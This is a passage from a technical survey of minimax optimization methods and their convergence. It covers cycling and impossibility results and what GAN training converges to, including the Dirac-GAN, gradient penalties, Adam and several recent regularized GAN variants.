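Hu and Simchi-Levi tested the update with fixed parameters (q = 1/16, L = 9) and no restarts, so the experiments bear on the comparisons and not on the global theorem. The first test function was x²/2 + xy + p(y) with

p(y) = 2ρ²(1 − cos(y/ρ))², ρ = 0.1.

Near zero, p(y) is about 50y⁴, so the origin attracts gradient methods but is not a solution. The solutions are near (−0.277, 0.277) and (0.277, −0.277). The second function has four variables and adds the separate game −x₁²/2 + x₁y₁ − p(y₁), whose origin is a non-strict local minimax point.

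The new method and two others, two-timescale EG and Kim and Kim's EG with a longer look-ahead and a growing ratio, started from the same 30 random points near the origin. The starting distances were about 0.00014 for the first function and 0.0002 for the second, and each run lasted 300,000 iterations. The new method approached the solutions on both functions. On the first function, the two EG methods approached the origin instead. On the second, x₁ and y₁ oscillated under both EG methods, while the other pair of variables again approached the wrong point.

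When Hu and Simchi-Levi removed the comparisons and kept everything else, their method also went to the origin. The full method jumps away from the origin because p rises to about 0.0007 within the sampling radius of 1/16. Once the gradient norm is under about 0.0002, the margin is below that value and some random moves pass the test.

The EG methods' failure at the wrong point is inherent, because the second derivatives there satisfy the methods' convergence conditions. The oscillation in x₁ and y₁ is partly due to the settings. For this pair, two-timescale EG needs a maximizer's step above 1, but the test used 1/36. With the same step, Kim and Kim's method needs a ratio of roughly 1,200, but the growing ratio had reached only about 310 when the runs ended. At that rate of growth, reaching 1,200 would take about six million iterations.

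A third test, on the function xy, ran the method with and without the margin. With the margin, the method accepted none of the random moves in 2,000 iterations and converged. Without it, the method accepted about half of them and kept making large jumps around the solution, because whenever x is not zero, half of all moves in y bring some gain, however small.

Hu and Simchi-Levi leave open whether a first-order method can find local minimax points that are not calm or have a singular full Hessian. They also leave open how many steps their method needs and how to set the margin when gradients and function values are noisy, as they are when training on batches of data.

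### Cycles that contain no stationary point

The methods in earlier sections have no global guarantee of converging only to local minimax points, because a run can stay bounded forever without approaching any stationary point. This problem has no counterpart in minimization.

Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, studied methods whose step sizes shrink gradually to zero and whose gradients may be noisy. Their analysis covers GDA, EG, OGD, the proximal point method and negative momentum, with simultaneous or alternating updates and with several ascent steps per descent step. In the long run, all of these methods follow the same differential equation, dx/dt = −f_x and dy/dt = f_y. They proved that the equation's attractors also attract all of these methods with arbitrarily high probability, and that an attractor can be a cycle with no stationary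 point on it. Such cycles occur even in games almost identical to xy, so the fact that EG escapes rotation on xy is a poor guide to how it behaves in other games.

They also found games in which a good solution is stable but a repelling cycle surrounds it, so that runs from outside never get in and noise can carry runs from inside out. A similar barrier appears in an example that Daskalakis, Golowich and colleagues (2022), in *STay-ON-the-Ridge*, use for experiments:

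f(x, y) = −xy − y²/20 + (1/10) S(u) y², with u = (x² + y²)/2,

where S is now a smooth switch that rises from 0 to 1 as u goes from 0 to 1. Near the origin, f curves downward in y and pulls the players in. Farther out, it curves upward in y and pushes them away. Averaging the pull over one turn puts the boundary at a distance of about 0.83 from the origin. In the experiments, GDA and EG converged from nearby starts and ran to the edge of the allowed square from distant ones. Follow-the-ridge did too, and it needed an even closer start than GDA.

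Hsieh and colleagues' results assume vanishing step sizes. With constant steps, EG and GDA can behave differently, as they do on −x² + xy. The analysis also does not cover Hu and Simchi-Levi's method, because that method keeps its steps constant within a trial and limits how far the players may move. A trial caught in a cycle keeps taking steps of roughly the same length, so it soon exceeds the limit and ends.

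### Games without a local minimax point

Letcher (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization*, obtained negative results that also cover constant step sizes. He calls an algorithm reasonable if it converges only to stationary points and almost surely avoids strict maxima, where every player would gain by moving in any direction. He then constructs a two-player game whose only stationary point is a strict maximum and in which both players' losses grow without limit far from the origin. In this game, any reasonable algorithm must either cycle or diverge to infinite losses. The game is not strictly zero-sum, because each player also has a private loss. In a zero-sum game, the two losses could not both become infinite.

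For the zero-sum case, he proves a narrower result, which concerns a list of existing methods that includes GDA, alternating GDA, EG, OGD and consensus optimization. The game is

f(x, y) = xy − x²/2 + y²/2 + x⁴/4 − y⁴/4.

Its only stationary point is the origin, where the minimizer is at a maximum in x and the maximizer is at a minimum in y. For small enough learning rates, all the listed methods almost surely stay bounded and never converge. The min-max problem has global solutions at x = 0 with y = 1 or y = −1, but they are not stationary points, and neither are the global solutions for −y⁴/4 + y²/2 − xy.

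Hu and Simchi-Levi's global theorem does not cover this game. The Hessian at the origin is invertible, as the theorem requires, but the game has no local minimax point and its curvature is unbounded. If we changed the game far from the origin to bound its curvature, without adding stationary points, their method would avoid the origin with probability 1 and restart forever.

Letcher also shows that training can miss a good solution even when one exists. He changes his first game only inside a tiny disc around the origin, making the origin a strict minimum for both players. If the disc is small enough, a run from a fixed distribution of starting points misses it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In a zero-sum game with such a small target, Hu and Simchi-Levi's random restarts would eventually hit it, but the expected waiting time would grow without limit as the disc shrank. Letcher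 leaves open whether cycles like those in his games arise in GANs and other large games.

### Global guarantees for a weaker target

Other methods achieve global convergence by accepting any stationary point. Daskalakis and colleagues consider games on a box, with each coordinate between 0 and 1. Their method starts from a corner and handles the coordinates one at a time. A coordinate is satisfied if its gradient is zero or if it sits at an edge of the box and its player would gain only by leaving the box. While working on one coordinate, the method follows a curve that keeps the earlier coordinates satisfied and the later ones fixed, which requires second derivatives. The convergence proof shows that a path from the corner cannot loop back on itself, using a parity argument of the kind used for Brouwer's fixed-point theorem rather than a quantity that decreases.

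In both of their examples, the method reached the origin from (−1, −1), including the one where GDA, EG and follow-the-ridge ran to the edge. But it is guaranteed to reach only what Daskalakis and colleagues call a local min-max equilibrium, which in practice is a point that meets a first-order condition. The origin meets this condition in the minimax game and also in the maximin game (3/2)x² + 2xy + y²/2.

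Dong, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex—Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods*, make the same exchange without Hessians and obtain a convergence rate. They add to f a penalty that is zero exactly where f_y = 0, then minimize the result jointly over x and y. Under regularity and compactness assumptions, the method finds a point with gradient norm at most ε in about 1/ε² gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. The regularity assumption holds, for example, if f_yy is invertible wherever f_y = 0, whatever the signs of its eigenvalues. In one of their examples, the objective has a stationary point at the origin and equals y² along x = 0 near it. The origin meets the method's stopping criterion even though the maximizer would gain by moving y in either direction.

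## What do generative adversarial networks converge to in training?

The games in the earlier sections are small enough to solve by hand. A GAN can have millions of parameters per player, and nobody can list its stationary points. Some researchers have therefore shrunk the GAN until they could solve it, and others have computed gradients and a few second derivatives of networks after training.

### The Dirac-GAN

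Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced a GAN to one parameter per player. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs the number x, and the discriminator gives a sample s the score y·s, where a high score means "generated". With the original GAN loss, the objective of this Dirac-GAN is

f(x, y) = −log(1 + e^(−xy)) − log 2.

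The only stationary point is the origin, where the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every sample the same score. There f_xx = f_yy = 0 and f_xy = 1/2, so near the origin the game behaves like xy/2. The origin is a non-strict local saddle point, and GDA fails on it as it does on xy. Mescheder and colleagues prove that every simultaneous step increases the distance from the origin. In their experiments, alternating steps circled it. Unequal learning rates did not help either. Heusel and colleagues' theorem assumes that the discriminator has a best response to each generator, but here it has none when x is not 0, because it can always gain by making y larger in magnitude.

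The objective of a real GAN can be flat in the same way. Suppose the generator reproduces the data exactly and the discriminator gives all samples near the data the same score. Small changes to the generator then leave the objective unchanged, so f_xx is zero. The objective curves downward in a discriminator parameter only if changing that parameter changes the scores of the data. In the Dirac-GAN, changing y does not change the data's score, because the sample 0 has score 0 for every y.

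Mescheder and colleagues argue that photographs fill only a thin region of the space of all possible pixel values, and that the discriminator's score can slope steeply in the directions that lead out of this region. The slope pushes the generator off the data, and nothing in the loss flattens it. Earlier work had proved local convergence for data that fill the whole space, under further assumptions. When data lie close to a thin region, the eigenvalues are so near the imaginary axis that GDA needs tiny steps to converge.

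### Gradient penalties make the point strict

The usual remedy is to penalize the discriminator's slope, meaning the gradient of its score with respect to the sample. The R1 penalty subtracts w/2 times the average squared slope on real data from the discriminator's objective, and R2 does the same with generated data. In the Dirac-GAN the slope is y everywhere, so both penalties equal (w/2)y². Adding either one keeps the solution at the origin, because the slope is already zero there, but changes f_yy from 0 to −w. The Schur complement is then (1/2)²/w = 1/(4w), which is positive, so the origin becomes a strict local minimax point.

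With equal step sizes, the eigenvalues of GDA are α1 μ, where μ now satisfies μ² + wμ + 1/4 = 0. The next table shows GDA with steps of 0.1.

| Penalty weight w | μ | Distance from the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.5i | grows by a factor of e in about 800 steps |
| 0.1 | −0.05 ± 0.50i | shrinks by a factor of e in about 270 steps |
| 1 | −0.5, twice | shrinks by a factor of e in about 20 steps |
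| 10 | −0.025 and −9.97 | shrinks by a factor of e in about 400 steps |

The rotation disappears at a penalty weight of w = 1. A much larger penalty flattens the discriminator so much that the generator gets little gradient from it, and the Schur complement falls in proportion.

Mescheder and colleagues extended the result to neural networks. They proved that simultaneous and alternating GDA with an R1 or R2 gradient penalty converge at a geometric rate if training starts near a solution and the step size is small enough. The theorem assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly. It guarantees convergence to a set of equivalent solutions rather than a single point, because many weight settings give the same network. The solution stays non-strict along the directions within this set, even with the penalty.

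WGAN-GP, a popular variant, does not converge on the Dirac-GAN because its penalty pushes the size of the gradient toward 1 instead of 0, so the discriminator keeps a slope even when the generator is perfect. On images, Mescheder and colleagues found that training without a penalty quickly collapsed to a few kinds of output. With R1, they trained stable models on all 1,000 ImageNet classes and on faces at 1024 × 1024 resolution.

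### Regularized losses since 2025

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built R3GAN around these penalties in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* R3GAN uses a relativistic loss, in which the discriminator scores each generated sample against a real one. They prove that training with this loss alone does not always converge and that adding R1 or R2 gives local convergence. If the real data sit at a single point, as in the Dirac-GAN, the relativistic loss differs from the ordinary one only by a constant, so it needs the penalty for the same reason.

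In their experiments, local convergence was not enough. On StackedMNIST, a dataset with 1,000 equally common kinds of image, they trained small networks with four losses:

| Loss | Kinds of image produced | Distance from the true mix (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|
| Relativistic, R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.078 |
| Ordinary, R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.927 |
| Relativistic, R1 only | training diverged | – |
| Ordinary, R1 only | training diverged | – |

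With R1 alone, the discriminator's gradient on generated samples exploded, and varying the penalty weight from 0.1 to 100 did not help the relativistic loss. Early in training, generated samples are far from the data, where R1 does little to constrain the discriminator. The theorem covers only runs that start near the solution.

On 256 × 256 photographs of faces, R3GAN reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2, the standard GAN it replaces. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images inside a pretrained network, and lower is better. The new loss accounts for little of the gain. In a step-by-step comparison, it lowered the FID of a stripped-down StyleGAN2 from 12.46 to 11.65, and modern network architectures then lowered it to 7.05. Huang and colleagues argue that the loss's stability allowed them to change the architecture.

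Later systems have also combined the relativistic loss with the two penalties. *Scalable GANs with Transformers* (2025) approximates the penalties with less computation by comparing the discriminator's scores for an image and for a slightly noisy copy. *AgentGarten* (2026) computes both penalties exactly for a video model whose discriminator is built on a frozen network.

*ROAD* (Li, You and Huang, 2026) trains a one-step text-to-image generator against a discriminator that gives each image many scores. The usual shortcut penalizes only the gradient of the average score, while *ROAD*'s Jacobian R1 penalizes the gradient of every score. Near an ideal solution where all scores are zero, the generator's gradient depends, to first order, only on the average score, so the shortcut should already damp the rotation there. Any benefit of the fuller penalty must therefore arise farther from the solution.

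Li and colleagues' runs also show that local stability guarantees little over a long run. The discriminator receives image features through a random mixing, which earlier designs draw once and keep. With a fixed mixing, FID improved quickly, then oscillated and slowly got worse, because the discriminator had adapted to that mixing. Its margin between real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0 when they swapped in a new mixing. Drawing a new mixing every 5,000 steps prevented the decline.

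### Trained GANs are usually not at Nash equilibria

In the Dirac-GAN, the generator can match the data. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, studied the case where it cannot. In their main example, the data follow a bell curve wider than any the generator can produce. They prove that several standard GAN losses then have no Nash equilibrium.

In one dimension, for example, the best available generator centers its samples on the data. Because the data spread wider than those samples, the best discriminator rates samples far from the center as more likely to be real. The generator would therefore gain by shifting all its samples to the left or right if the discriminator stayed fixed, but not if the discriminator could respond. The solution behaves like the origin of −(3/2)x² + 2xy − y²/2, where the minimizer gains by moving only if the maximizer does not respond.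 When the data are instead narrower than anything the generator can produce, an equilibrium does exist for the two Wasserstein losses studied.

Farnia and Ozdaglar then trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits (MNIST) and celebrity faces (CelebA) for 200,000 generator steps, froze the discriminator, and trained the generator for another 10,000 steps. In all six cases, the objective fell rapidly and the images lost their quality. At a Nash equilibrium, the generator could not have lowered the objective. But a run that had settled at a non-Nash point and a run that had never settled could both produce this result, and 10,000 steps may take the generator outside the neighborhood where a local equilibrium rules out improvement.

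Berard, Gidel and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at the Optimization Landscapes of Generative Adversarial Networks*, looked at second derivatives directly. They trained GANs with two losses, the non-saturating loss and WGAN-GP, on three datasets:

- 10,000 numbers drawn from a mixture of two bell curves, with one hidden layer of 100 units per network
- MNIST digits, with convolutional networks
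- CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, with a residual network

One study of GAN training computed the largest eigenvalues of the players' Hessians and of the Jacobian, the matrix that governs GDA near a stationary point, at the best-performing parameters of each run. The gradients there were small, so the runs were close to stationary points. Most of these points also appeared stable, though only the largest eigenvalues were computed. The eigenvalues had large imaginary parts, which is direct evidence that the rotation seen in toy games also occurs in real GANs.

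In every case the generator was at a saddle point of its own loss, not a minimum, so it could lower that loss by changing only its own parameters. One large negative eigenvalue of the loss's Hessian is enough to prove that the generator is not at a minimum, so the finding does not depend on computing all the eigenvalues. The models still scored well, and Berard and colleagues question whether a GAN needs to reach a Nash equilibrium to perform well.

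A generator at a saddle point is expected at a local minimax point, but it does not prove that these points are local minimax. Proving that would require computing the Schur complement, which was not done, and showing that the discriminator is at a local maximum of its objective. On CIFAR-10 with the non-saturating loss, the discriminator was also at a saddle point, so it could still improve and the point was not local minimax.

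These measurements are early evidence from small networks. Most of the eigenvalues come from a handful of runs, and the largest ones give little information about flat directions, which determine whether a minimax point is strict.

### Divergence, cycling and convergence in one small GAN

Grimmer, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Limiting Behaviors of Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization via Continuous-Time Systems*, compared three methods on a GAN more complex than the Dirac-GAN but simpler than a practical one. The data are the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The generator adds a vector g to random noise, and the discriminator is a logistic classifier with weights d, where g and d each have 3,072 entries. The main runs used batches of ten images and a step size of 0.2, and each player started at distance 1 from the origin. Runs with other batch sizes behaved similarly.

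Simultaneous GDA spiraled outward, alternating GDA settled into a stable cycle, and extragradient (EG) converged to a small region around the origin. Grimmer and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared size of g and d. As the penalty's weight increased, simultaneous GDA stopped diverging and began to cycle, and the cycle shrank to a point at a weight between 0.4 and 0.6.

The three behaviors match those on xy, but the second derivatives do not fully explain them. The objective as printed curves downward in d at the origin, by a quarter of the combined variance of the data and the noise, and is flat in g. GDA should therefore converge there by the small-step test. Its divergence may come from a step size that is too large for directions in which the images vary strongly. The experiment shows that the choice of method can determine whether a GAN converges, but not that GDA fails on this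 GAN at every step size.

### Why Adam beats plain gradient steps

*Towards Better Understanding of Adaptive Gradient Algorithms in Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) notes that GAN results get much worse when plain gradient steps replace Adam. In *Dissecting adaptive methods in GANs*, Jelassi, Dobre and colleagues (2022) asked which part of Adam accounts for the difference. They split each update into length and direction, then combined Adam's length with the plain gradient's direction.

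The combination matched Adam on a residual-network GAN trained with the WGAN-GP loss and on StyleGAN2. The opposite combination diverged after one step. With plain steps, the WGAN-GP model's final FID was four times Adam's. Fixed-length steps along the plain gradient were enough for the WGAN-GP model but not for StyleGAN2.

These experiments use a single length for a whole layer or network, so the results count against the idea that GANs need Adam mainly because it gives each parameter its own step size, as Zhang and colleagues' example of a robust point would suggest. The results do not rule out that separate step sizes affect which points are stable, because Jelassi and colleagues compared image quality, not convergence.

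Their explanation is that with plain steps, one network learns much faster than the other. They prove this on an artificial dataset with two possible samples, using a linear generator and a small discriminator. For every choice of step sizes, plain GDA with high probability ends with a generator that produces either a blend of the two samples or neither of them. With normalized steps, the generator learns both. The discriminator learns one sample first, and a generator that learns at the same speed can copy it before the discriminator shifts toward the blend.

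Jelassi and colleagues trained a convolutional GAN with Adam on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs at many ratios of discriminator to generator step size. The best models used ratios between 0.1 and 1 and did not converge, since their gradients stayed about as large as at the start. As the ratio grew, the gradients shrank, as the theorems on large γ predict, but the images got worse. Part of the decline may come from the setup, because a large ratio can leave the generator undertrained after a fixed number of epochs. Gradients can also shrink because the discriminator has become too confident to give the generator a useful training signal.

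Evidence for extragradient versions of Adam is positive but modest. On the mixture of two Gaussians, Berard and colleagues found that full-batch extragradient reached small gradients while plain gradient descent did not. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, ExtraAdam, which combines extragradient with Adam's steps, gave slightly better image scores than Adam, which sometimes ended at unstable points. For the non-saturating loss on MNIST, they set the discriminator's learning rate to a quarter of the generator's, so the stable points they found there do not depend on the discriminator learning faster than the generator.

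Two findings fit the analysis of Adam near a stationary point, where positive momentum and a tiny δ (the constant in Adam's denominator) both hurt. The best StyleGAN2 and R3GAN recipes use no momentum. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) reports that GANs trained with Adam leave regions of good performance, and that a larger δ prevents this. It proposes that this happens because many parameters have small gradients in those regions, but Adam still moves them by about the full learning rate.

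### Controlled-Minimax

In *Controlled-Minimax* (October 2026), Luo, Chen and Zhu report large improvements on StyleGAN2-ada, a version of StyleGAN2 that augments its training data. They trained for seven days on each dataset with nine settings of two control parameters. The table shows the final FID and, in brackets, how much it fluctuated during the last day.

| Dataset | Baseline | Best of nine settings |
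|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3.37 (0.24) | 2.91 (0.02) |
| Cats (LSUN), 256 × 256 | 10.48 (0.44) | 8.18 (0.16) |
| Faces (FFHQ), 1024 × 1024 | 7.81 (0.39) | 5.46 (0.16) |

Twenty-five of the 27 runs beat the baseline, so picking the best setting does not explain the gain. The paper does not report repeated runs of the same setting.

The theory behind the method does not explain the gain either. Luo and colleagues model training as an object moving with friction. They prove that if the friction exceeds twice a bound on the second derivatives, the parameters' velocity decays to zero whatever the signs of the Hessian's eigenvalues. But enough friction stops an object anywhere, and their model counts every point with zero velocity as an equilibrium, even if the gradient there is not zero. The theorem therefore does not show which points attract training.

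Their algorithm also differs from the model. Rearranged, its update is

x_new = x − η(1 − λ) f_x + ηβ A f_y

y_new = y + η(1 − λ) f_y + ηβ Aᵀ f_x

where η is the learning rate and A pairs the first parameter of x with the first of y, the second with the second, and so on. The friction λ only shortens the steps, by between 0.1% and 10% in the experiments. The β term gives each player some of the other's gradient. On the game −xy it pulls both players toward the origin, and on xy it pushes them outward, although the two games differ only in the sign of x. The pairing of parameters in a neural network is arbitrary, so there is no reason to expect the term to damp rotation in general. The results on images are worth repeating, but they are not yet evidence for the control theory.

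### How far the local theory carries over

**Losses that are not zero-sum.** The generator usually minimizes the non-saturating loss, −log D(generated sample), instead of log(1 − D(generated sample)), because its gradients are stronger early in training. The two losses give the same Jacobian at an ideal solution, where the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every sample. The stability results, including the need for a penalty, therefore carry over there, but they can fail elsewhere. For example, suppose one player chooses x to minimize x²/2 + xy/2 and the other chooses y to minimize y²/4 + 2xy. This game has the same Jacobian as an example by Berard and colleagues. The origin is a strict Nash equilibrium, yet when both players use gradient descent with the same step size, they move away from it, however small the step. This cannot happen at a strict local saddle point of a zero-sum game when the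 steps are small.

Gradients from small batches keep the parameters moving even around a stable point, so most GANs use a running average of the generator's weights instead of the final weights. On the Dirac-GAN, this average orbits the solution more closely than the generator does but does not reach it.

Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, use the average during training by penalizing the difference between the images of the current and averaged generators, which pulls the current generator toward the average. They prove that a pull of any positive strength makes the solution attracting in a continuous-time model of the Dirac-GAN. The average plays the same role for the generator as the slow copy v does for the maximizer in Hu and Simchi-Levi's method. The same calculation for −x² + xy, with equal learning rates and a slow average, shows that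 the origin becomes stable once the pull's strength slightly exceeds 2, enough to cancel the outward push from −x².

On face images, the method lowered the FID of ProjectedGAN, a GAN whose discriminator uses a pretrained network, from 3.90 to 3.15. For StyleNAT, a transformer-based GAN, FID rose slightly, from 2.17 to 2.27.

Practitioners often keep the checkpoint with the best score, which may not be where the run would settle. In *ROAD*, runs with a fixed mixing peaked long before the end. Berard and colleagues examined such checkpoints, and one of the networks they measured was at an unstable point but performed about as well as the stable ones. A method that converges reliably may therefore not produce better images.

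### Has a GAN missed a better local minimax point?

None of these experiments shows a GAN missing a local minimax point that would have been a better model. Showing that would require finding such a point in a trained network, checking the second-order conditions there, confirming that the usual training method moves away when started nearby, and comparing the images generated before and after.

Two results come close to showing that GDA is repelled by a good local minimax point in GAN training. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on three bell curves, follow-the-ridge found a better model than GDA and EG at what appears to be a local minimax point, but they did not test whether GDA would leave that point if it started there. In the theorem of Jelassi and colleagues, plain GDA runs until it reaches an approximate local equilibrium, where the generator has blended the two samples. Normalized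 steps find a better model, but the theorem does not establish that this model is a local minimax point. The theorem therefore shows GDA settling at a poor solution rather than being repelled by a good one.
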